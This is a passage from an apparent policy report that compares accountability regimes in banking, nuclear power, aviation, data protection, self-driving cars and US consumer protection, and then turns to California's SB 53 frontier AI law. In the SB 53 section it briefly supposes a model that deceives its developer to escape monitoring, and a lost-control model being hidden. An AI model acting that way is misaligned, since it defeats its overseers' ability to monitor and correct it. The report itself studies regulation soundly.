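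A law that clearly names who is responsible can still fail if it defines the risk badly. An order from 2005 had already given most buildings a "responsible person" for fire safety in the shared areas, but people disagreed about whether that duty covered the outer walls. Parliament settled the point only in 2021, four years after the Grenfell fire.

The original bill for the 2022 act would also have made accountability more personal by requiring each building to have a building safety manager. Ministers removed the role while the bill was in Parliament because flat owners would have had to pay for it. Cost is a simpler explanation than a wish to avoid blame, both here and for the regulator that California's legislators dropped from SB 1047.

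Enforcement figures up to 2026 can't yet show whether the act works. Most of the duties on accountable persons started only in January 2024, and the regulator planned to spend five years, from April 2024, calling in existing buildings for assessment. If a case took as long as TSB's, a failure in January 2024 would lead to a penalty in 2029. Even when a law clearly names the accountable party, enforcement depends on whether the body that party answers to has enough staff. The regulator's best-known problem has been with a separate job, approving new construction, where developers have waited months longer than the official target of 12 weeks.

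### Operators of nuclear plants

Nuclear liability law predates any disaster at a commercial plant. In the 1950s, American manufacturers were reluctant to build power reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't cover the worst case. A 1957 US government study estimated that such an accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. That year, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined compulsory insurance with a limit on total liability.

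International conventions agreed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963 made the principle more explicit. They channel all liability for a nuclear accident to the plant's operator, whoever was at fault. (In the United States, victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance covers the supplier as well.)

Suppose a valve fails at a reactor, and the fallout ruins a farmer's crop. One company designed the valve, a second installed it, and a third inspected it. Under ordinary negligence law, the farmer might spend years finding out which company was careless, and that company might have no money to pay him. Under channelling, he sues the operator and has to prove only that the accident damaged his crop. The operator must have insurance or other funds set aside, and has almost no defences apart from acts of war. It can usually recover the money only from a supplier whose contract allows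 it, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

Under this arrangement, victims may get less than they lost. The revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, requires countries to make operators liable for at least €700 million per accident, and many countries set a cap. Japan has no cap. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owed more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, roughly 100 times the convention's minimum. TEPCO couldn't pay without an enormous state rescue, so even without a cap, the accountable party didn't bear the whole cost.

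Suppliers are safe from victims' claims even if they made a mistake. In 2016 a Tokyo court dismissed a case that thousands of people had brought against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi over the Fukushima reactors. But in 2010 India's legislators, remembering the 1984 gas leak from an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, gave nuclear operators a right to recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. American reactor makers stayed away, and India abandoned that right in December 2025. Channelling seems to be partly a fair way to simplify claims and partly a condition that suppliers set for taking part.

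Liability doesn't oblige an operator to explain anything, so a safety regulator has to ask the questions. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and that the regulators had been too close to TEPCO, the plant's operator. Victims knew exactly whom to sue, but Japan still had no body willing to ask TEPCO hard questions before the accident.

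### Companies behind self-driving vehicles

A driver who runs a red light commits an offence. If software is driving, the person in the driver's seat may have done nothing wrong, and existing law doesn't clearly make anyone else responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before a vehicle can legally drive itself in Great Britain, a company must get it authorised and agree to answer for how the vehicle drives. The act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity". It may be the carmaker or the software developer, but it must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

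The vehicle must drive legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human. While it's driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the vehicle issues a valid request. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, even if none of the company's engineers was careless. Withholding safety information from regulators, or falsifying it, is a crime that can lead to prison.

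Injured people don't have to wait for any of this, because under an earlier law, from 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. They should therefore get compensation quickly, even if finding out what went wrong takes years.

Few of these provisions have had a real test. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from 2026. The act shows that a legislature can name in advance the company that must answer, but it doesn't show that regulators will punish that company.

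### Naming someone before a disaster

Governments sometimes name an accountable party before a catastrophe. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act before any serious accident at a commercial reactor, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act before self-driving cars were common on British roads. The banking and building rules came after catastrophes, perhaps because public anger had made vagueness more dangerous than precision.

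On 6 March 2018, the British government asked the law commissions, independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, to carry out the review that led to the vehicle law. Twelve days later, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The crash may have influenced the commissions' advice, but it can't have prompted the review.

Each of the two early laws met an industry's need. Reactor makers wouldn't build without a limit on their liability, and self-driving companies couldn't sell their cars if owners might be prosecuted for the software's mistakes. An AI developer can release a chatbot without any such law, so it has less reason to ask for one. The self-driving case would therefore be a poor guide to general-purpose AI, except where a company can't get insurance or customers until somebody settles who pays.

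The self-driving law fits the blame explanation poorly in another way. In the earlier model, a minister did best by keeping her own regulators out of the law. But the Automated Vehicles Act makes the transport secretary responsible for authorising vehicles, so if an authorised car kills someone, people will ask why the department approved it. Ministers accepted that risk of blame, perhaps because they expected credit for a new industry. The banking regime fits the model better, since the regulators are independent of ministers and take much of the blame.

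These four laws show that governments can name who must answer without a disaster prompting them. They can't show how often that happens, because they were chosen for naming someone.

### Whether named people become scapegoats

A company could use a named-person rule to blame one manager and protect everyone else. TSB's case gives this worry some support, because Abarca was the only executive the regulators fined over the migration, even though the PRA also found serious failings in the bank as a whole.

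The details of the case weaken the claim that Abarca was a scapegoat, punished for what others did. The law firm Macfarlanes points out that the PRA's findings were about his own conduct, particularly the assurance he gave to the board, not about his subordinates' mistakes. He was also well placed to question SABIS, because he had run its Spanish arm before joining TSB. The PRA credited him with being instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date in November 2017. It would be more troubling if a regulator fined a manager for a subordinate's secret fraud.

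Regulators also don't seem to automatically punish whoever is named. From 2022 to October 2024, the FCA closed 28 cases against senior managers without action and took action in only two, according to figures the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained through a freedom of information request.

But an investigation can do harm even if it finds no wrongdoing. Mark Turner of the consultancy Kroll told the newspaper City AM that long investigations can damage careers without evidence of wrongdoing, and can cost more in legal fees than the eventual fine (*FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*, 2024). Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025) reports that FCA investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average, so a manager who did nothing wrong might spend five years under suspicion. The PRA's evaluation also recorded a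 concern that nervous firms might appoint only people who resemble their existing executives.

The danger grows if the named person can't control the risk. The Mills Review, published in July 2026, looked at AI in retail financial services and found that no respondent wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. But it also found, as Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) explains, that when AI systems act by themselves while humans monitor them, it may be clear which manager is accountable yet hard for her to show meaningful control, and so to prove that she took reasonable steps. Suppose a bank's AI agent approves 40,000 loans in a night and the manager's team reviews 50 of them. The regulators' existing rules don't establish whether 50 is reasonable, and the review called for more guidance. Without it, managers could end up with only what Nguyen and colleagues call "nominal responsibility".

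### How rarely regulators punish anyone

Sanctions under the banking regime are certainly rare. By City AM's count, the FCA had opened 68 investigations into senior managers since 2017 and penalised two people. Including the PRA's penalty on Abarca and an FCA fine in October 2024, the public record by the end of that year held at least four names:

| Person | Position | Sanction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
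| Jes Staley | Chief executive of Barclays | £642,430 fine in 2018; in 2023, a decision to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles | Trying to identify a whistleblower; later, approving a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein |
| Carlos Abarca | Chief information officer of TSB | £81,620 fine in 2023 | Inadequate oversight of a supplier |
| Paul Steel | Financial adviser | £850,000 fine and a ban | His role in the British Steel pension scandal |
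| Kristo Käärmann | Chief executive of the payments company Wise | £350,000 fine in 2024 | Not telling the FCA about a tax penalty |

A tribunal upheld Staley's ban in 2025, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in an article on a similar case, but reduced his fine to about £1.1 million. For comparison, 58,700 people held at least one approved senior manager role in March 2025, according to the FCA's *Total number of individuals within scope of Senior Managers and Certification Regime*.

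The parliamentary commission had wanted executives to answer for failures on their watch, but of these four, only Abarca was a large-bank executive penalised for an operational failure in his own department. Staley's and Käärmann's cases were about a lack of honesty or openness, which regulators could punish without a detailed list of each manager's responsibilities.

More recent figures are mixed. The FCA opened 12 senior manager cases in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024. It then opened seven in the nine months to July 2025, including three against chief executives, though Ashurst suspects they work at smaller firms. In the year to March 2026, the FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million and issued 21 bans, but it doesn't say how many of them were senior managers. The FCA can also restrict a senior manager's approval without the person's agreement,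 but it didn't do so in the last two financial years.

Rare sanctions could mean that a rule is ineffective or that it works so well that few people break it, so evidence on conduct is more useful than a count of penalties. In the PRA's evaluation, 94% of the senior managers who responded, and 96% of the firms, said that the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. These figures are weak evidence because a bank may hesitate to tell its regulator that the regulator's flagship policy has failed, and the PRA itself advised caution for this reason. The roughly 120 firms that took part were also less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions covered, according to Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*.

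More persuasive evidence comes from an independent survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, which asked bank employees whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose modestly, from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, and these employees had less reason to flatter anybody. But the regime began in 2016, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. The group of employees surveyed also widened over the period, and nobody surveyed a similar industry without such a rule.

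Pay cuts are a harder test of the regime than opinions. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events after which they cut the bonus of someone responsible. The PRA couldn't confirm that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent than its older pay rules had.

Most accountability under the regime takes place before anyone is fined, so penalty figures miss much of it. When PRA supervisors write to a bank about a serious risk, they increasingly ask which senior manager will deal with it. In 2019, about 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Screening can also keep unsuitable people out of senior roles without a formal refusal. Firms withdrew 98 applications for such roles in the year to September 2020, while the PRA had never formally rejected one, though some of those candidates may have left for unrelated reasons. The law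 firm Latham & Watkins reports that regulators see the regime as having succeeded more as a deterrent.

The regime has probably made it clearer inside banks who is responsible for what, and has given supervisors somebody to question. None of the evidence shows that banks now have fewer failures.

### Whether firms respond with paperwork

The paperwork objection is strongest against the part of the regime that covers people below the senior managers. This much larger group, about 168,500 people in March 2025, holds jobs in which mistakes could seriously harm a firm or its customers, and employers must certify every year that each person is fit for the job. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that firms complained of thousands of assessments a year, and that several said the certificate had become a formality. Most of the 58 responses favoured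 taking the requirement out of the law. Many responses came from firms that bear the cost, but the complaint is plausible, since a manager who has to certify 300 people every January is unlikely to think hard about each of them.

Another sign that firms comply only superficially is that they seldom report misconduct. They must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports on senior managers, although it oversees some 7,850 senior management roles. Either bank executives very rarely break the rules or firms avoid recording their misconduct.

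The evidence on the senior managers themselves is more favorable. Some firms told the PRA that the regime had led to better handovers between executives and clearer responsibilities for the board. Handover notes matter when, for example, a new head of IT needs to know that a supplier failed its last three tests.

The UK government and regulators want to halve the administrative burden of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime while keeping individual accountability. In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA expects would contribute to savings of £229.9 million a year for firms, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Far fewer roles would also face enhanced checks by regulators, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager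 and Certification Regime* (2026).

The changes would also let firms fill certain senior roles by notifying the regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers have warned that this could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), still before the House of Commons in late November 2026, would also remove the statutory requirement for Statements of Responsibilities, which record who answers for what. The regulators could keep requiring them under their own rules, but could later relax those rules without a vote in Parliament.

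## Industries where responsibility was delegated or shared

The fourth premise is that gaps in a rule's text lead to gaps in its enforcement. Rules that name a responsible person have few such gaps, so testing the premise also requires cases where a law delegated responsibility, split it between authorities or left it vague. Examples are the Boeing 737 MAX, EU data protection and a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. The American ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices looks like a counterexample, because it is vague but a regulator has enforced it for decades.

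### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

A new airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Because the FAA has limited staff, it has relied for more than 50 years on manufacturers' own employees to do some of the checking. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this worked:

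1. The FAA authorised Boeing as an organisation to do certification work, under a system it had set up in 2005.
2. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives did the work. Boeing was still their employer, but in this role they were supposed to represent the FAA.
3. The FAA chose which tasks to hand over. It was meant to delegate low-risk and well-understood designs and stay directly involved in anything novel or critical to safety.
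4. The representatives used tests and inspections to establish that the delegated parts met the rules.
5. The FAA reviewed their work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issued the certificate.

The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91.

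The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. The software relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crew lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

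#### What the FAA didn't know

In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly and how a faulty sensor would affect it. These concerns reached colleagues at Boeing but not the FAA.

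The representatives had to check compliance, but in several cases no rule required them to report a safety concern to the FAA, so not all of their silence was a violation. This gap in the rules supports the fourth premise, because the FAA couldn't act on problems it never heard about.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in flight testing had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane had not.

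The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached conclusions similar to those in the committee's report, which could have a political slant because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the process didn't make Boeing's representatives independent enough. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure".

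Missing information only partly explains the FAA's weak enforcement against Boeing. By 2015 the FAA was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against the company. It settled them all for $12 million and a promise of improvements, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing fell short. The *Washington Post* reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA hadn't demanded the extra money. FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. The settlement specified a duty, a forum and a penalty, but the FAA didn't use the penalty until February 2021, almost two years after the second 737 MAX crash, when it charged Boeing $5.4 million of the possible $24 million.

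#### The prosecution

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, and the department agreed to put the prosecution on hold for three years while Boeing met certain conditions. According to AVweb's *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement (UPDATED)*, $1.77 billion of this was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' beneficiaries. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

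Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, Mark Forkner, whom they accused of misleading the FAA about how much training pilots would need (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*). His lawyers said Boeing and FAA officials were using him as a scapegoat (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). A jury acquitted him of all charges in March 2022, and one juror told reporters that the problem was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to the magazine FLYING.

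On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, as a lawyer for the crash victims' families recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. That May, the department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, which the judge rejected in December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

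In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. In return, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including $445 million for the victims' families, according to *Boeing strikes $1.1 billion deal with Justice Department over deadly 737 Max* (Richer, 2025). The deal also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported when the judge dismissed the charge that November.

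Some of the families asked an appeals court to reverse the dismissal. The Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The 2021 agreement stated clearly that a breach would expose Boeing to prosecution, and the department itself found a breach, but Boeing never stood trial on the charge. The families could still sue in civil court, and in August 2026 a federal jury awarded $29 million to relatives of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

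#### How Congress changed the delegation law

In 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, Congress extended delegation further. A new law required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation later showed that safety required a limit. The law can't have caused the failures in certifying the MAX, because the FAA had approved the plane in 2017.

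Congress removed that clause in December 2020, according to the notes to *Title 49* of the U.S. Code. The FAA must now audit each authorised company's unit at least every seven years. It must also assign its own safety staff to advise and monitor representatives at the large manufacturers. Neither the FAA nor the company may stop a representative from talking to FAA staff.

U.S. law now also requires the FAA to approve each new representative, and it allows personal fines for supervisors at airliner manufacturers who interfere with a representative's work. Interference includes undue pressure and giving representatives conflicting work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Manufacturers must also give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that, like MCAS, can change a plane's flight path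 without a command from the crew.

### A lead regulator for each company

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, clearly assigns accountability. For example, a company that learns of a leak of personal data must normally report it to a data protection authority within 72 hours. The authority can fine a company that doesn't up to €10 million or 2% of its global turnover, whichever is higher. For the most serious violations of the GDPR, the limits are €20 million and 4%.

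It was difficult to decide who would enforce these duties against companies that operate across Europe. Under the "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead, so that the company doesn't face a different decision in every country. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute, and the lead authority must follow its ruling.

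Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main EU base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the biggest cases. Critics suspected it of being lenient with companies that bring Ireland jobs and tax revenue.

Two complaints that the privacy group noyb filed in May 2018 are unusually easy to compare, because they accused Google and Facebook of the same thing: forcing users to consent to the use of their data. The French authority took the Google case itself, because it found that Google's Irish office didn't yet make the relevant decisions and so no lead authority existed. It fined Google €50 million within eight months, in January 2019. The Facebook complaint went to Ireland, and the fine took more than four and a half years. Some of the delay was justified, because Facebook's case depended on a harder legal question, whether a contract with users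 could justify personalised advertising. But the case also had to go through an extra round of objections from other authorities.

Those objections also changed the results:

| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's explanations to users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook's legal basis for advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook's transfers of data to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

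Penalties under the same law for the same company's conduct differed greatly depending on who had the final say. In the Facebook advertising case, the authorities also disagreed about whether Meta had broken the law on the main point, so the larger fine did not result only from a tougher approach to penalties.

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can bypass the lead authority and take temporary action if it shows an urgent need. Norway, which follows the GDPR without being an EU member, banned Meta from using certain personal data for advertising in July 2023, and fined the company one million kroner a day when it didn't comply. The European Data Protection Board later told Ireland, Meta's lead authority, to extend the ban across the European Economic Area.

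Collecting the fines was harder still. By early 2026, the Irish authority had imposed about €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to Irish press reports. Under Irish law, a company that appeals doesn't have to pay until the courts have ruled. Companies may still owe the unpaid fines, but appeals delay payment by years.

The GDPR does have a gap in its duties on regulators. It gives a company 72 hours to report a leak, but only requires a lead authority to submit its draft decision "without delay". In 2025 the EU adopted a procedural regulation to fix this. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft, with up to 12 more in the most complex cases. The regulation doesn't change which authority leads a case, and it won't speed up appeals in national courts. The fourth premise holds here in an altered form: a precise duty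 on a company can still go unenforced for years if the regulator's own duties are vague.

### The test driver in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake, but she was looking at her phone.

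In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash, but also that failures by Uber and Arizona had contributed to it.

Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings, so it couldn't predict her path properly. Once it identified the danger, it waited another second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent needless braking. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

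The company had recently cut the crew from two people to one. Its managers could check on video whether drivers were paying attention, but rarely did. The NTSB traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight. The state had welcomed self-driving companies and had no process for checking their safety plans before they tested on public roads. Federal guidance on such tests was voluntary.

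Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, and the governor suspended the company's testing in the state. In 2019, a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in 2023 and received three years of probation. Nobody in Uber's management or the state government faced charges.

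#### Whether she was a "moral crumple zone"

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, people may blame its human operator, who had only limited control. This blame protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

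Vasquez fits part of this description. She was the only person convicted over the crash, although her employer and the state had also contributed to it. People are also bad at watching a machine that almost never requires intervention, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert.

But Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone depends on the operator having little control, and Vasquez could have prevented the crash. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and one main task. The concept also fits the prosecution better than the investigation, since the NTSB's report publicly detailed Uber's failures. Vasquez is best described as a partial crumple zone, because she deserved some of the blame she received but was alone in facing legal consequences.

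The pilots of the two Boeing planes that crashed are a better example. Boeing had relied on pilots to correct an MCAS malfunction, but most of them didn't know MCAS existed. Some critics still questioned the pilots' skill after the crashes.

Of the four cases, Arizona's gives the strongest evidence for the fourth premise. Ordinary traffic and criminal law placed a clear duty on the person behind the wheel, which prosecutors could enforce, but no comparable rule required Uber to keep two people in the car, monitor its drivers or submit a safety plan. The prosecutor may also have decided not to charge Uber because it is hard to prove that a company committed a crime. But if Arizona had made a state regulator responsible for safety, that regulator could have acted before the crash without proving any crime.

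### A vague rule with an active enforcer

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It doesn't mention privacy, passwords or software. Under a definition Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A company still has to work out for itself whether, say, storing passwords without encryption is illegal.

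The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has nevertheless used Section 5 against technology companies many times. In 2012 it sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times and stole payment details of more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham argued that it hadn't been told what security measures the law required. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the company had fair notice that careless security could be unfair. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC has also used Section 5 against misleading claims about AI.

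#### How the FTC makes the rule precise

For a first violation, the FTC usually can't impose a fine under Section 5 alone, and Wyndham paid none. The commission instead obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that sets requirements for the company, and it can seek civil penalties if the company violates the order. In 2025 the maximum penalty was about $53,000 per violation, so the total can be large when a practice affects millions of people.

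In Facebook's case, the FTC started with a vague statute and ended with something close to a rule naming the person responsible. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order not to mislead users about their privacy. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million users, the FTC accused Facebook of violating the order. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, and it did pay. That was more than all the fines the Irish authority had imposed under the GDPR by early 2026. A new order also required Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to certify the company's compliance personally, with possible penalties for a false statement.

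The FTC ordered LabMD, a medical testing company, to adopt a "reasonable" security programme after a file on about 9,300 patients leaked. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because it didn't say clearly enough what LabMD had to do. The FTC then began writing more specific orders. Although courts accepted a vague law, the FTC had to write precise orders under it before it could punish anyone.

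The Supreme Court imposed another limit in 2021, when it ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the commission couldn't make companies repay consumers under a provision the agency had used for decades. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in the case to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC can still recover money by other routes, but they are slower and cover fewer cases. A company that harms people through a new practice may therefore keep its profits and only be ordered to stop.

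Broad discretion also makes enforcement depend on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, a company whose AI tool could generate fake reviews. By then the commission had new leadership and the White House had a new AI policy, although Section 5 and the facts of the case were the same.

Section 5 of the FTC Act is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because it is vague about conduct but fairly clear about most of the accountability relation. Businesses answer to the FTC, which can demand documents and testimony and then issue an order. AI documents that leave out both the body people answer to and the consequence have a more serious gap, because an agency can decide over time what "unfair" means but can't easily give itself the power to demand evidence.

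### What decided each case

| Case | Duties on the company | Enforcer | Access to information | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certification | Detailed, but with gaps about passing on concerns | Often deferred to Boeing | Poor, because Boeing's staff held it | Access to information |
| Boeing's prosecution | Clear | Found a breach but dropped the case | Good by 2021 | A willing enforcer |
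| EU data protection | Clear | One lead authority, with no fixed deadline | Good | A willing enforcer |
| Uber's test car | Few before the crash | No state body with the job of checking safety | Poor before the crash, good afterwards | Precise duties |
| US consumer protection | Vague until the FTC issues an order | Usually active | Good | A willing enforcer |

These judgements are rough, because the three factors affect one another. A more determined FAA would have asked Boeing more questions, and so would have had better information. Ireland was slow for several reasons, including appeals and difficult law, so "willing" in its case has to include having the means and the deadlines to act.

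The fourth premise is therefore too simple. Its prediction failed for Section 5, which was enforced vigorously despite its vague text, and clear terms didn't prevent weak enforcement against Boeing or long delays in Ireland. The most damaging gaps concerned the enforcer. Nobody had to tell the FAA about a danger, the Irish authority had no deadline, and no Arizona official had to check Uber's plans. A vaguely worded duty was easier to fix, as long as a regulator already had the power to investigate and wanted to use it.

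Four cases can't show how common each pattern is, especially since one was an obvious place to look for a counterexample to the premise. But they suggest checking whether an AI law specifies, besides the duty itself, which body must act, by when, and how that body will learn what the company knows.

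## Who must answer under frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws are more specific than government strategies and guidance, which often omit who the responsible party must answer to and what happens if it fails. California, New York, Illinois, the EU and South Korea have all enacted duties for the companies that build the largest models, and for most of those duties it is clear who is responsible and which regulator oversees them. The laws are much less specific about whether any individual must answer, and about who answers if the regulator does nothing.

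### California

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to every developer above its computing threshold. "Large" developers, those that also have revenue above $500 million, have the most duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.

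The company must then comply with its own framework, so the state can punish it for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each model can help someone make nerve agents. The Attorney General can sue if the company skips a test. But if the company loosens the promise first, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

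*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this division of labour. Companies design the safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Both arguments are reasonable, but the arrangement gives companies their own reason to write vague frameworks, since a framework with few definite promises is hard to break.

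The incident-reporting rule does better on the accountability test. A developer must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours, and must work out for itself which one that is. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

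The reporting duty covers all frontier developers, but only large ones face the penalty. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that hid a fatal loss of control over its model would break the law without facing this penalty. For smaller developers, the rule therefore answers the first four questions of the test but not the fifth.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Unless a catastrophe results, the theft of a model or the loss of control over one counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception makes a catastrophe more likely. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the California and EU rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report.

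#### Employees and directors

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. An employee who is punished for reporting can sue the company herself. If she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

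Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. A director who receives these reports would find it harder to claim, as senior British bankers did after 2008, that they didn't know about a problem. But the law doesn't require any particular director to act on the reports.

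### New York and Illinois

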